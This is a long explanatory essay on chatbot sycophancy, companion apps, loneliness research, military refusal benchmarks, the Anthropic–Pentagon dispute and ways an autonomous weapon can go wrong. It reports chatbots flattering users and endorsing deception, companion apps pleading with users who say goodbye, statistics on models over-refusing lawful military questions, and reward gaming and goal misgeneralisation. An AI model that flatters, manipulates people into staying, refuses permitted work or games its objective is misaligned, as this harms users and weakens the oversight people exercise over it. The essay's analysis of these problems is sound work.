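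Rewarding a chatbot for time spent has much the same effect. After the candid response, the man may put down his phone and ring his sister, which ends the session. The flattering response invites him to complain about her for another twenty minutes. A company can get the same result without training on session length. If it tests two versions on users and keeps the one with longer sessions, it selects for the same behaviour with each release.

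Leading AI models flatter people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 of them and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants in total, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and to repair things with others. These results concern AI advice in general, so companion apps may be better or worse.

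### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had recognised the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

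The update combined several changes, including some to the model's memory of past chats, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably made things worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. The same thing happens in the loan example when the weight on approval passes 0.43, although OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

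OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results of its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction than to the testers' impressions, and later described the release as "the wrong call".

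OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy in future, and to let worries about a model's personality block a release even when users rate it well. In an earlier statement, which Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. All of this is OpenAI's own early assessment, so outsiders can't tell which of the changes did the most damage.

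### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

OpenAI sells ChatGPT as an assistant, but many people use such assistants for company. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of them used a general-purpose assistant, and only 5% used an app designed for companionship.

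The researchers then ran a trial with the same people to see how a chatbot's warmth affects its users over time. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the internal activity of an openly available model. Adding more of it made the model friendlier, more personal and more likely to claim feelings, and subtracting it made the model cold and formal. Each participant talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional matters or British politics.

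In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the month, they found the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones. Yet people who used a warm version felt an average of 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and became more eager to seek AI companionship in future. At the end of the month, warm and cold versions had made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health. People who had discussed their feelings had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics.

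Among participants, 23% came to want the chatbot more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a warm version causes this in one more person out of every 23 than a cold version does, and in one more out of every 11 if the conversations are also emotional. Participants' sadness rose mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access, so some of it may have been ordinary regret at losing a routine. The participants also came from the general population, whereas the lawsuits over companions concern much more troubled people.

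According to the trial, users' ratings are a flawed proxy because developers usually collect them after single conversations, when warmth is most attractive. The ratings therefore overestimate how much people will like a warm model later. Moderate warmth appealed to participants most, and the warmest version put them off. When the researchers measured 100 commercial and open models, the typical one from 2025 was already fairly close to that moderate level.

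### What apps do when users say goodbye

The provider's interest conflicts most plainly with the user's wishes when the user wants to leave. De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellbeing companion, 11.5% included a goodbye. People were more likely to say goodbye after exchanging more messages, so an app often receives a clear signal that someone is about to leave.

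The researchers then tested six popular apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. After GPT-4o had exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, they cued it to say goodbye with a line such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged which ones were manipulative. Typical examples were "You're leaving already?" and a plea not to go because the chatbot existed only for the user. Some replies ignored the goodbye, and others described grabbing the user by the arm.

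| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Carried advertising |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. De Freitas and colleagues think an app's design goals explain the difference, because Flourish is built around mental health, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras. But a single contrasting app is weak evidence, and Chai had the lowest rate of the other five even though it carried advertising. The researchers also picked popular characters at random on three of the apps, and users create the characters on Character.ai, so a character there may beg the user to stay because a fan wrote it that way. The provider still decides which characters to promote and how to train the model, so it bears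 some responsibility, but the figures can't show whether anyone at these companies intended the characters to beg.

Begging users to stay does keep them in the conversation longer. In an experiment, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes to a companion the researchers had built, then said goodbye. The companion answered some of them politely and the rest with one of five manipulative lines. After the polite answer, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages on average. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. The other four lines also kept people longer than the polite answer did.

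Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained why people stayed. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they were leaving. An app that counts minutes would record these people as engaged. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon an app and criticise it to others, which gives providers a reason to stop using them. But needy and coercive lines drew the harshest reactions. A provider could drop those and keep the line that provokes curiosity, which had held people longest and annoyed very few.

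### Do companions make people less lonely?

The answer depends a good deal on the kind of companion and on what researchers compare it with. The evidence on physical robots mostly comes from older people. The review *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults* describes three studies of pet robots, the same class of device as Paro, and all three reported benefits. In one, older people looked after a robot parrot that hatched from an egg and grew up, and afterwards their loneliness scores differed significantly from those of a control group. Another relied on interviews, in which people may have praised the robot out of politeness because it was a gift.

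*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, a meta-analysis of eight randomised trials with 611 participants, is less encouraging. Only three trials contributed results on loneliness, with 95 people using the machines and 95 in control groups. The average effect favoured the machines, but the margin of error ran from a very large benefit to a large harm. Because the analysis pools robots with conversational software, it also can't show whether a robot that someone can hold does better than a voice or text.

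Some studies of talking software have found benefits too. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older people who lived alone and had an AI smart speaker. Those who used it often were less lonely two months later, though people whose spirits were already improving may have talked to it more. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, which found that companion chatbots relieve loneliness because people feel heard.

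Chatbots do less well when the alternative is another person. In a trial with new college students, a chatbot immediately lifted mood, according to Metko's summary in the newsletter BrainPost, but 404 Media reported that only students who texted a randomly chosen human became significantly less lonely. For *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) gave 183 people either a companion chatbot or word games to use every day for three weeks. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and it didn't prove addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the word games were more habit-forming four weeks after the trial.

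One of the largest experiments, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 981 people to nine ways of using a chatbot for four weeks. Participants used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, exchanging more than 300,000 messages in total. The researchers found no significant effect of any condition on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

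People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse in every condition. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use at random, so the result may mean that heavy use does harm, as is often assumed, or that lonely people turn to a chatbot more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without one. Four of the eleven authors worked for OpenAI, according to the title page of the first version of Fang and colleagues' paper, although a link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't favor the company.

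In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to answering that question by taking the chatbot away. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group saw more people in person and became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, a small change equal to about a tenth of the usual spread in scores. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

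A tool can apparently reduce human contact even if nobody designed it for company or uses it that way. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. This differs from becoming emotionally attached to a chatbot. About 84% used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

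The result needs some caution. The participants knew they had given up AI and may have expected to feel more sociable. About 14% of the two-week group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group, though adjusting for this gave similar results. Everyone had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to their chatbots. General emotional state and wellbeing didn't improve. A housebound man with no colleagues or relatives to ask for a recipe might gain nothing from giving up ChatGPT.

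Longer studies have followed people who use chatbots for company, without assigning anyone to do so. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Greater chatbot use predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use didn't predict feeling more disconnected later. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, but only 439 of them took part again about a year later. It links sustained companionship with lower wellbeing, partly because people had less contact with other humans.

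Together, the trials suggest that a chatbot can make someone feel better for an evening, but there is little sign that it makes people less lonely over weeks. A provider that measured only mood at the end of each chat would see the short-term benefit but would not learn whether users became less lonely.

### A state writes its own values in

China doesn't let providers settle these matters alone. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, five government bodies, including the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, published rules on human-like AI interaction services on 10 April 2026. The rules took effect on 15 July. Duball explains in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the rules limit how models may behave and make providers liable if they don't comply.

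China's earlier rules on generative AI dealt mainly with content, algorithms and data. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attributes the new rules to concerns about emotional dependence, manipulation and psychological harm, especially among children and older people. The change is important because a chatbot could avoid every forbidden topic and still make an older user emotionally dependent on it.

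According to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*, Article 19 requires providers to give users a convenient way to exit. An exit button may not be enough. When De Freitas and colleagues studied how companions respond to goodbyes, participants saw a prominent "End Conversation" button as soon as the companion had answered their goodbye, but manipulative replies still kept many of them talking. The rule's effect will depend largely on whether Chinese regulators treat a chatbot's pleading as an obstacle to leaving.

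The rules also build the state's own interests into the companion. According to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), their stated aims include national security and the public interest as well as individual rights. These aims can conflict. A lonely man may be glad that the state stops his chatbot from begging him to stay, but he may not want the state to influence the chatbot's replies at all when he complains about the government.

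## Should a language model built for civilians keep its limits in military use?

The same general-purpose language model can keep a widower company and summarise intercepted messages for an army. Its developer trained it to refuse certain requests, mostly with the public in mind. Some of those refusals will obstruct lawful military work.

Suppose someone asks a model how insurgents in a particular region hide roadside bombs. If the question comes from a stranger on the internet, the developer can't tell whether he wants to avoid a bomb or plant one. But if it comes from a sergeant who has to clear a road there, a refusal could get her soldiers killed.

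If one in 500 members of the public who ask this question means to plant a bomb, and helping him does 1,000 times as much harm as an answer does good to anyone else, then 500 answers do 1,000 units of harm and 499 of good, so it is better to refuse everyone. On a military network, perhaps only one user in 50,000 means harm. Answering all 50,000 still does 1,000 units of harm, but it does 49,999 of good, even if an answer is no more useful to a sergeant than to a student. With numbers like these, the army is right to want the refusal removed, even though the developer is right to train it into the public model.

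Other limits depend less on who is asking. A soldier may relay an unlawful order, and a model too unreliable to choose targets is no more reliable when an officer asks it to.

A language model would become part of an autonomous weapon if engineers let it pick targets for a drone that attacks without anyone's approval. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refuses to allow that use, which led to a long legal dispute with the Pentagon. A model that answers a sergeant's question is not an autonomous weapon, and neither is software that only recommends targets. According to the headline of Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, the American military said that humans made the final decisions when it used such tools against Iran.

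### How often models refuse soldiers' questions

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, tried to measure the problem. They work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes language models for the military. U.S. Army veterans, including one who had spent 20 years in the special forces, wrote 221 questions without help from AI. They aimed for questions that soldiers often ask but that a model would probably treat as unsafe.

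The researchers put these questions to 31 public models and three military ones. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, another language model judged whether the reply was an outright refusal, a deflection, or an admission that the model didn't know. The researchers had first used the judging model alone, but its own safety training led it to mark many full answers as refusals.

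| Model | Answered | Refused outright | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 63.7% | 33.8% | 2.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1% | 41.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6% | 83.3% | 0.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7% | 69.7% | 21.3% |
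| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0% | 96.7% | 0.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0% |

The remaining replies were either blank or claims of ignorance. Blank replies made up 12.8% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's total. The researchers think filters that run alongside the model caused the blanks. A military operator could probably switch off these filters more easily than it could change the model itself.

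The company that made EdgeRunner 20B started with gpt-oss-20b, a public OpenAI model that refused 97.0% of the questions, and gave it military training. The resulting model refused 96.7%. An army that buys a "military" model may therefore still get the limits that a civilian developer chose. EdgeRunner Medium, which the company built from a French firm's model, refused only about a third. FitzGerald and colleagues modified EdgeRunner 20B to remove most of its refusals, which slightly reduced its average performance on other military tasks.

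These rates don't measure how often a model would refuse on an ordinary day at a headquarters, because the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse. A model would answer most military questions, such as those about fuel, leave or the weather. The researchers also tested the public versions of commercial models, and a version that the supplier has adapted for government may behave quite differently.

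FitzGerald and colleagues argue that closed military models should never refuse. Their results are good evidence that models mistakenly refuse too often, but they don't support eliminating refusals, because the researchers meant every question in the test to be legitimate. A model that answered everything would get a perfect score, even if it would also help a commander plan a reprisal against a village.

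Someone who thinks a military model should never refuse could reply that soldiers are already subject to orders, military law and courts-martial, and that nobody expects tools such as maps to provide a further check. That is a fair answer for a model that only supplies information to trained people, but a weaker one for a model that carries out a series of tasks by itself, because there may be nobody at the intermediate steps to notice an unlawful action.

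### Testing models on military rules

A model also needs to know the rules that soldiers must follow. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this knowledge, developed at Virginia Tech with partial funding from the U.S. Navy's research office. The test is based on three American texts: the Pentagon's manual on the law of war, Marine Corps training material on rules of engagement, and the Joint Ethics Regulation, which covers matters such as officers' financial disclosures.

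The researchers split the texts into clauses with one requirement each and sorted the clauses into 12 categories, such as the treatment of detainees and the law of neutrality. They arranged the categories around the "OODA loop", a standard description of military decisions in four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. Then they had a Claude, GPT or Gemini model write a multiple-choice question with three options from the exact wording of each clause. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, people checked that the source supported the correct answer and ruled out the other two. They also reviewed the questions for violent content, so that models wouldn't refuse merely because of an alarming word. This left 519 questions.

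In one question, a unit has found a target whose destruction would bring a significant military advantage and probably kill 15 civilians. The model must identify the main constraint on the attack. The correct option restates the rules of proportionality and precautions. A model can choose it by recognising those rules, without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive, as an officer would have to.

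Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B, a small open model, to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Random guessing would score about 33%. Even the stronger models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees than on well-defined rules, such as those on when a unit may fire. Models were also better at spotting facts in a scenario than at weighing conflicting values.

Refusals were rare. Johns and colleagues define the false refusal rate as the percentage of valid questions that a model declines to answer because of its safety training or filters. Qwen 3 Next 80B had the highest rate, at 1.7%, and refused nine questions. DeepSeek R1 refused seven, Llama 3 8B and Claude 4.5 Haiku six each, Claude 3.5 Haiku three, and a version of Llama 4 two. The other models refused none.

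The Chinese model Qwen declined questions about neutrality, perhaps because they touched on borders and sovereignty. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused some questions about permission to fire, where words like "engage" seem to have triggered their limits on violence. The breakdown by category warrants some caution, because the paper reports that DeepSeek R1 refused in nine categories but counts only seven refusals for it.

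Many of the models were old when the researchers presented the benchmark in May 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023, and GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku from 2024. The researchers also favoured small open models, because an army might want to run them on equipment in the field. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the best models an army could buy now.

A model's refusal rate can depend heavily on the choice of questions. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions and none of ARMOR's. DeepSeek R1 refused fewer of the veterans' questions than any other public model, but had the second-highest refusal rate on ARMOR. A model can evidently know the rules of war and still decline to help with lawful work, so a buyer would need to test both its knowledge of the rules and its willingness to help.

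Johns and colleagues reach a different conclusion than EdgeRunner's researchers. They want developers to train models to distinguish lawful requests from prohibited ones and refuse only the latter. They also suggest a separate program that checks a model's answers against military doctrine and sends doubtful cases to a person. Their approach seems more sensible than abolishing refusals, but a multiple-choice test can't show whether it would work in a real operation, with faulty sensors and an enemy trying to deceive the model.

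### Anthropic's two limits

Developers can limit a model through its training or through the contract under which they supply it. Anthropic has done both, as Judge Rita Lin described in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The facts in this part of her ruling are mostly undisputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic can't see what the military asks these models, and can't alter them or shut them down after delivery. Its contract terms allowed the Pentagon to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms,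 so it relied on the Pentagon to follow them.

For a while this caused little trouble. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. One recorded problem with refusals came in 2025, when the ordinary commercial Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

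The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a clause permitting any lawful use.

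Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering. He said Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. He argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

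Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's worries understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the other that it is indispensable.

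Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

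They did not reach an agreement, but the military kept using Claude for a time. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic's models supported American operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

### Two statutes, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the laws behind the designations have different procedures. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act can take its case directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the other designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders of 27 February, before Lin in San Francisco. The two laws also define a supply-chain risk differently.

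| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who might cause the harm** | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| **What they might do** | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| **Court** | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
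| **Result** | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

Lin held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not such an act. The government explained its actions only in a four-page memorandum by Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic at the same time. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had largely dropped this argument, and it conceded that Claude posed no greater technical risk than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

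The remaining claim was that the Pentagon could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps the statute requires, including explaining to Congress why less drastic measures would not be enough. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

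The D.C. Circuit had seemed more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April, it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court gave less weight to financial harm to one company than to the danger of judges managing the supply of military technology during a war.

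Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September ruling, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that they read "manipulate" in § 4713 to cover Anthropic's training of Claude not to perform certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the law applies to a supplier's conduct regardless of motive.

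Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, the only dissenter, argued that "manipulate" should mean something hostile or deceptive because it appears beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Otherwise the government could blacklist any contractor that honestly enforced a lawful restriction it disliked. The National Law Review adds that, on the majority's reading, even a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying might count as a supply-chain risk.

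Under the majority's reading, a developer's attempt to align a model can itself be the supply-chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited past refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved them. Lin had examined updates more closely, noting that a new Claude model must completely replace the old one and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test it first.

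Both rulings can stand because they concern different government decisions under different laws. Katsas and Rao said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions and accepted that § 3252 requires hostile intent. The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in their defence work. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not extend the ban to the rest of the federal government or revive Hegseth's order against all commercial dealings, which the government no longer defends.

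The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin concluded that the government acted because Anthropic had criticised it, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected the contract term. The courts reviewed different sets of decisions, so their rulings do not formally contradict each other, but Hegseth made both designations on the same day and in the same dispute.

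On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the majority had stretched a law designed for hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that cites Reuters. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

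### Who should set the limits?

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but not the chief executive of a technology company. Many people already put values into a weapon before it reaches a commander, and a supplier that reserves the right to forbid certain uses adds another set that no voter approved. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter an essential technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

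Commanders also need tools that behave predictably. A planner who doesn't know whether a model will help has to prepare a second plan that doesn't use it. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. If that is accurate, it would be a poor arrangement for a base under missile attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

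Freedom Bunker quotes Michael as saying on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms prohibit "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, and that weapons developers are exactly who is in the Pentagon's supply chain. His complaint covers more than the two limits in Lin's account, which says Anthropic had agreed to drop most of the others.

Anthropic's best argument for keeping the limits is that its model isn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A developer has seen its model fail in ways that a customer may not have, and an unreliable autonomous weapon could kill the wrong people before anyone could intervene. Anthropic can make this argument without questioning a general's judgement about a particular battle, because the argument is about what its product can safely do.

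Both sides can cite the unpredictability of language models. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They took this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude, but it is at least as good a reason to keep such a model away from decisions to kill. The same concern applies to the models the Pentagon might buy instead.

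The reliability argument may not last. If a future Claude passed demanding tests as part of a weapon, Anthropic would have to drop the limit or defend it on moral grounds. It has already begun to make a moral defense, telling the court that removing its restrictions would contradict its "deeply held values". Those values may be admirable, but the democratic objection to a company making this choice is much stronger when the choice rests on moral grounds.

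That objection is less convincing for surveillance. Elections are supposed to let citizens control their government, and a government that watches its citizens on a large scale may find it easier to control them. The promise to use Claude only lawfully also gives limited reassurance if, as Anthropic argues, the law hasn't caught up with what AI can do. The Pentagon could answer that Congress should change the law, but that may take years, and a company that has to decide this month whether to sign a contract can reasonably decline in the meantime.

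A company's right to decline the Pentagon's terms doesn't include a right to be its supplier. If commanders can't accept Anthropic's terms, they can buy another model, and Amodei offered to help them switch. It is harder to say what else the government may do to a company that refuses. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, warned that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government replies that Claude can reach government systems inside other contractors' products, so not renewing Anthropic's own contract would leave the risk in place. Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already deal with unwanted subcontractors, and that Michael's memorandum had never mentioned the problem.

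It also matters whether a supplier puts a limit in the contract or trains it into the model. A commander can read a contract term before the operation and plan around it, but it works only if she obeys it. A trained refusal works even when the user doesn't want it to, but nobody knows exactly when it will occur, and the veterans' questions suggest that it will block a good deal of lawful work. An army could reasonably accept a few clear contractual limits while asking the supplier to remove trained refusals that serve no purpose on a military network.

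Neither kind of limit binds a competitor. As OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement, Amodei reportedly told his staff that the agreement's safeguards were "safety theater". If he was right, Anthropic's refusal kept Claude, but not language models in general, out of autonomous weapons.

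## How can a weapon depart from what its designers intended?

Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to fight by itself. A weapon can be unreliable in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Five things could cause the earlier hypothetical drone, which searches a district for rocket launchers mounted on lorries, to make an attack its designers never intended.

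| Cause | How the drone goes wrong |
|---|---|
| **Badly specified objective** | Engineers reward it for each launcher it destroys and for nothing else. It attacks a launcher parked against a hospital wall. |
| **Goal misgeneralisation** | In every training scene, the launcher led the column. The drone learned to hit the lead vehicle, and today an aid lorry is in front. |
| **Distribution shift** | It trained on pictures from the summer. In January it takes a snow-covered timber lorry for a launcher. |
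| **Recognition error** | On a clear day, on a road like those in its training pictures, it takes a lorry carrying pipes for a launcher. |
| **Deception by the enemy** | Enemy soldiers bolt drainpipes to the roof of a bus, and the drone attacks the bus. |

### Wrong goals and wrong identifications

One way to sort these cases is to ask whether the drone would still have attacked if it had identified everything correctly. It would still have hit the launcher by the hospital, because its objective gave no weight to the patients. It would also have hit the aid lorry, because it had learned to hit whatever was in front. The drone had the wrong goal in both cases, so they are alignment failures in the strict sense. Correct identification would have saved the timber lorry, the pipe lorry and the bus.

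The difference affects how the drone should be fixed. A better camera might save the timber lorry, but it wouldn't protect the hospital. It could even put more hospitals at risk, because the drone would find more launchers parked beside them.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on preventing harm from very capable AI, traces misalignment to the same two sources. It calls the first specification gaming, where a flawed reward or flawed training data gives a system an incentive to do something its designers don't want. Colijn and Podar (2025) give a military example in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*. An army wants fewer enemy fighters in an area, so it tells a weapon to minimise the sound of gunfire there. The weapon attacks building sites and firework displays. Recognising gunfire perfectly would prevent those attacks, but the weapon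 might still score well by destroying the microphones or shooting its own side's riflemen.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a case of goal misgeneralisation in a video game. An AI agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training, reaching the end of the level almost always coincided with getting the coin, so the agent learned to go to the end. It kept going there when the coin was somewhere else.

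*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the term in its title only for systems that competently pursue the wrong goal, so a drone that becomes confused and flies into a hill doesn't count. This makes some cases hard to classify. Colijn and Podar imagine a surveillance drone that is supposed to track enemy movements but follows aid convoys because it treats them as suspicious. They call this goal misgeneralisation, but the drone may just be bad at telling aid lorries from army lorries. Engineers could check by testing whether the drone can tell the lorries apart when that is its only task.

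The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) found little evidence that goal misgeneralisation was then a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI. But researchers had seen it in narrow systems, and a weapon that does one job is a narrow system.

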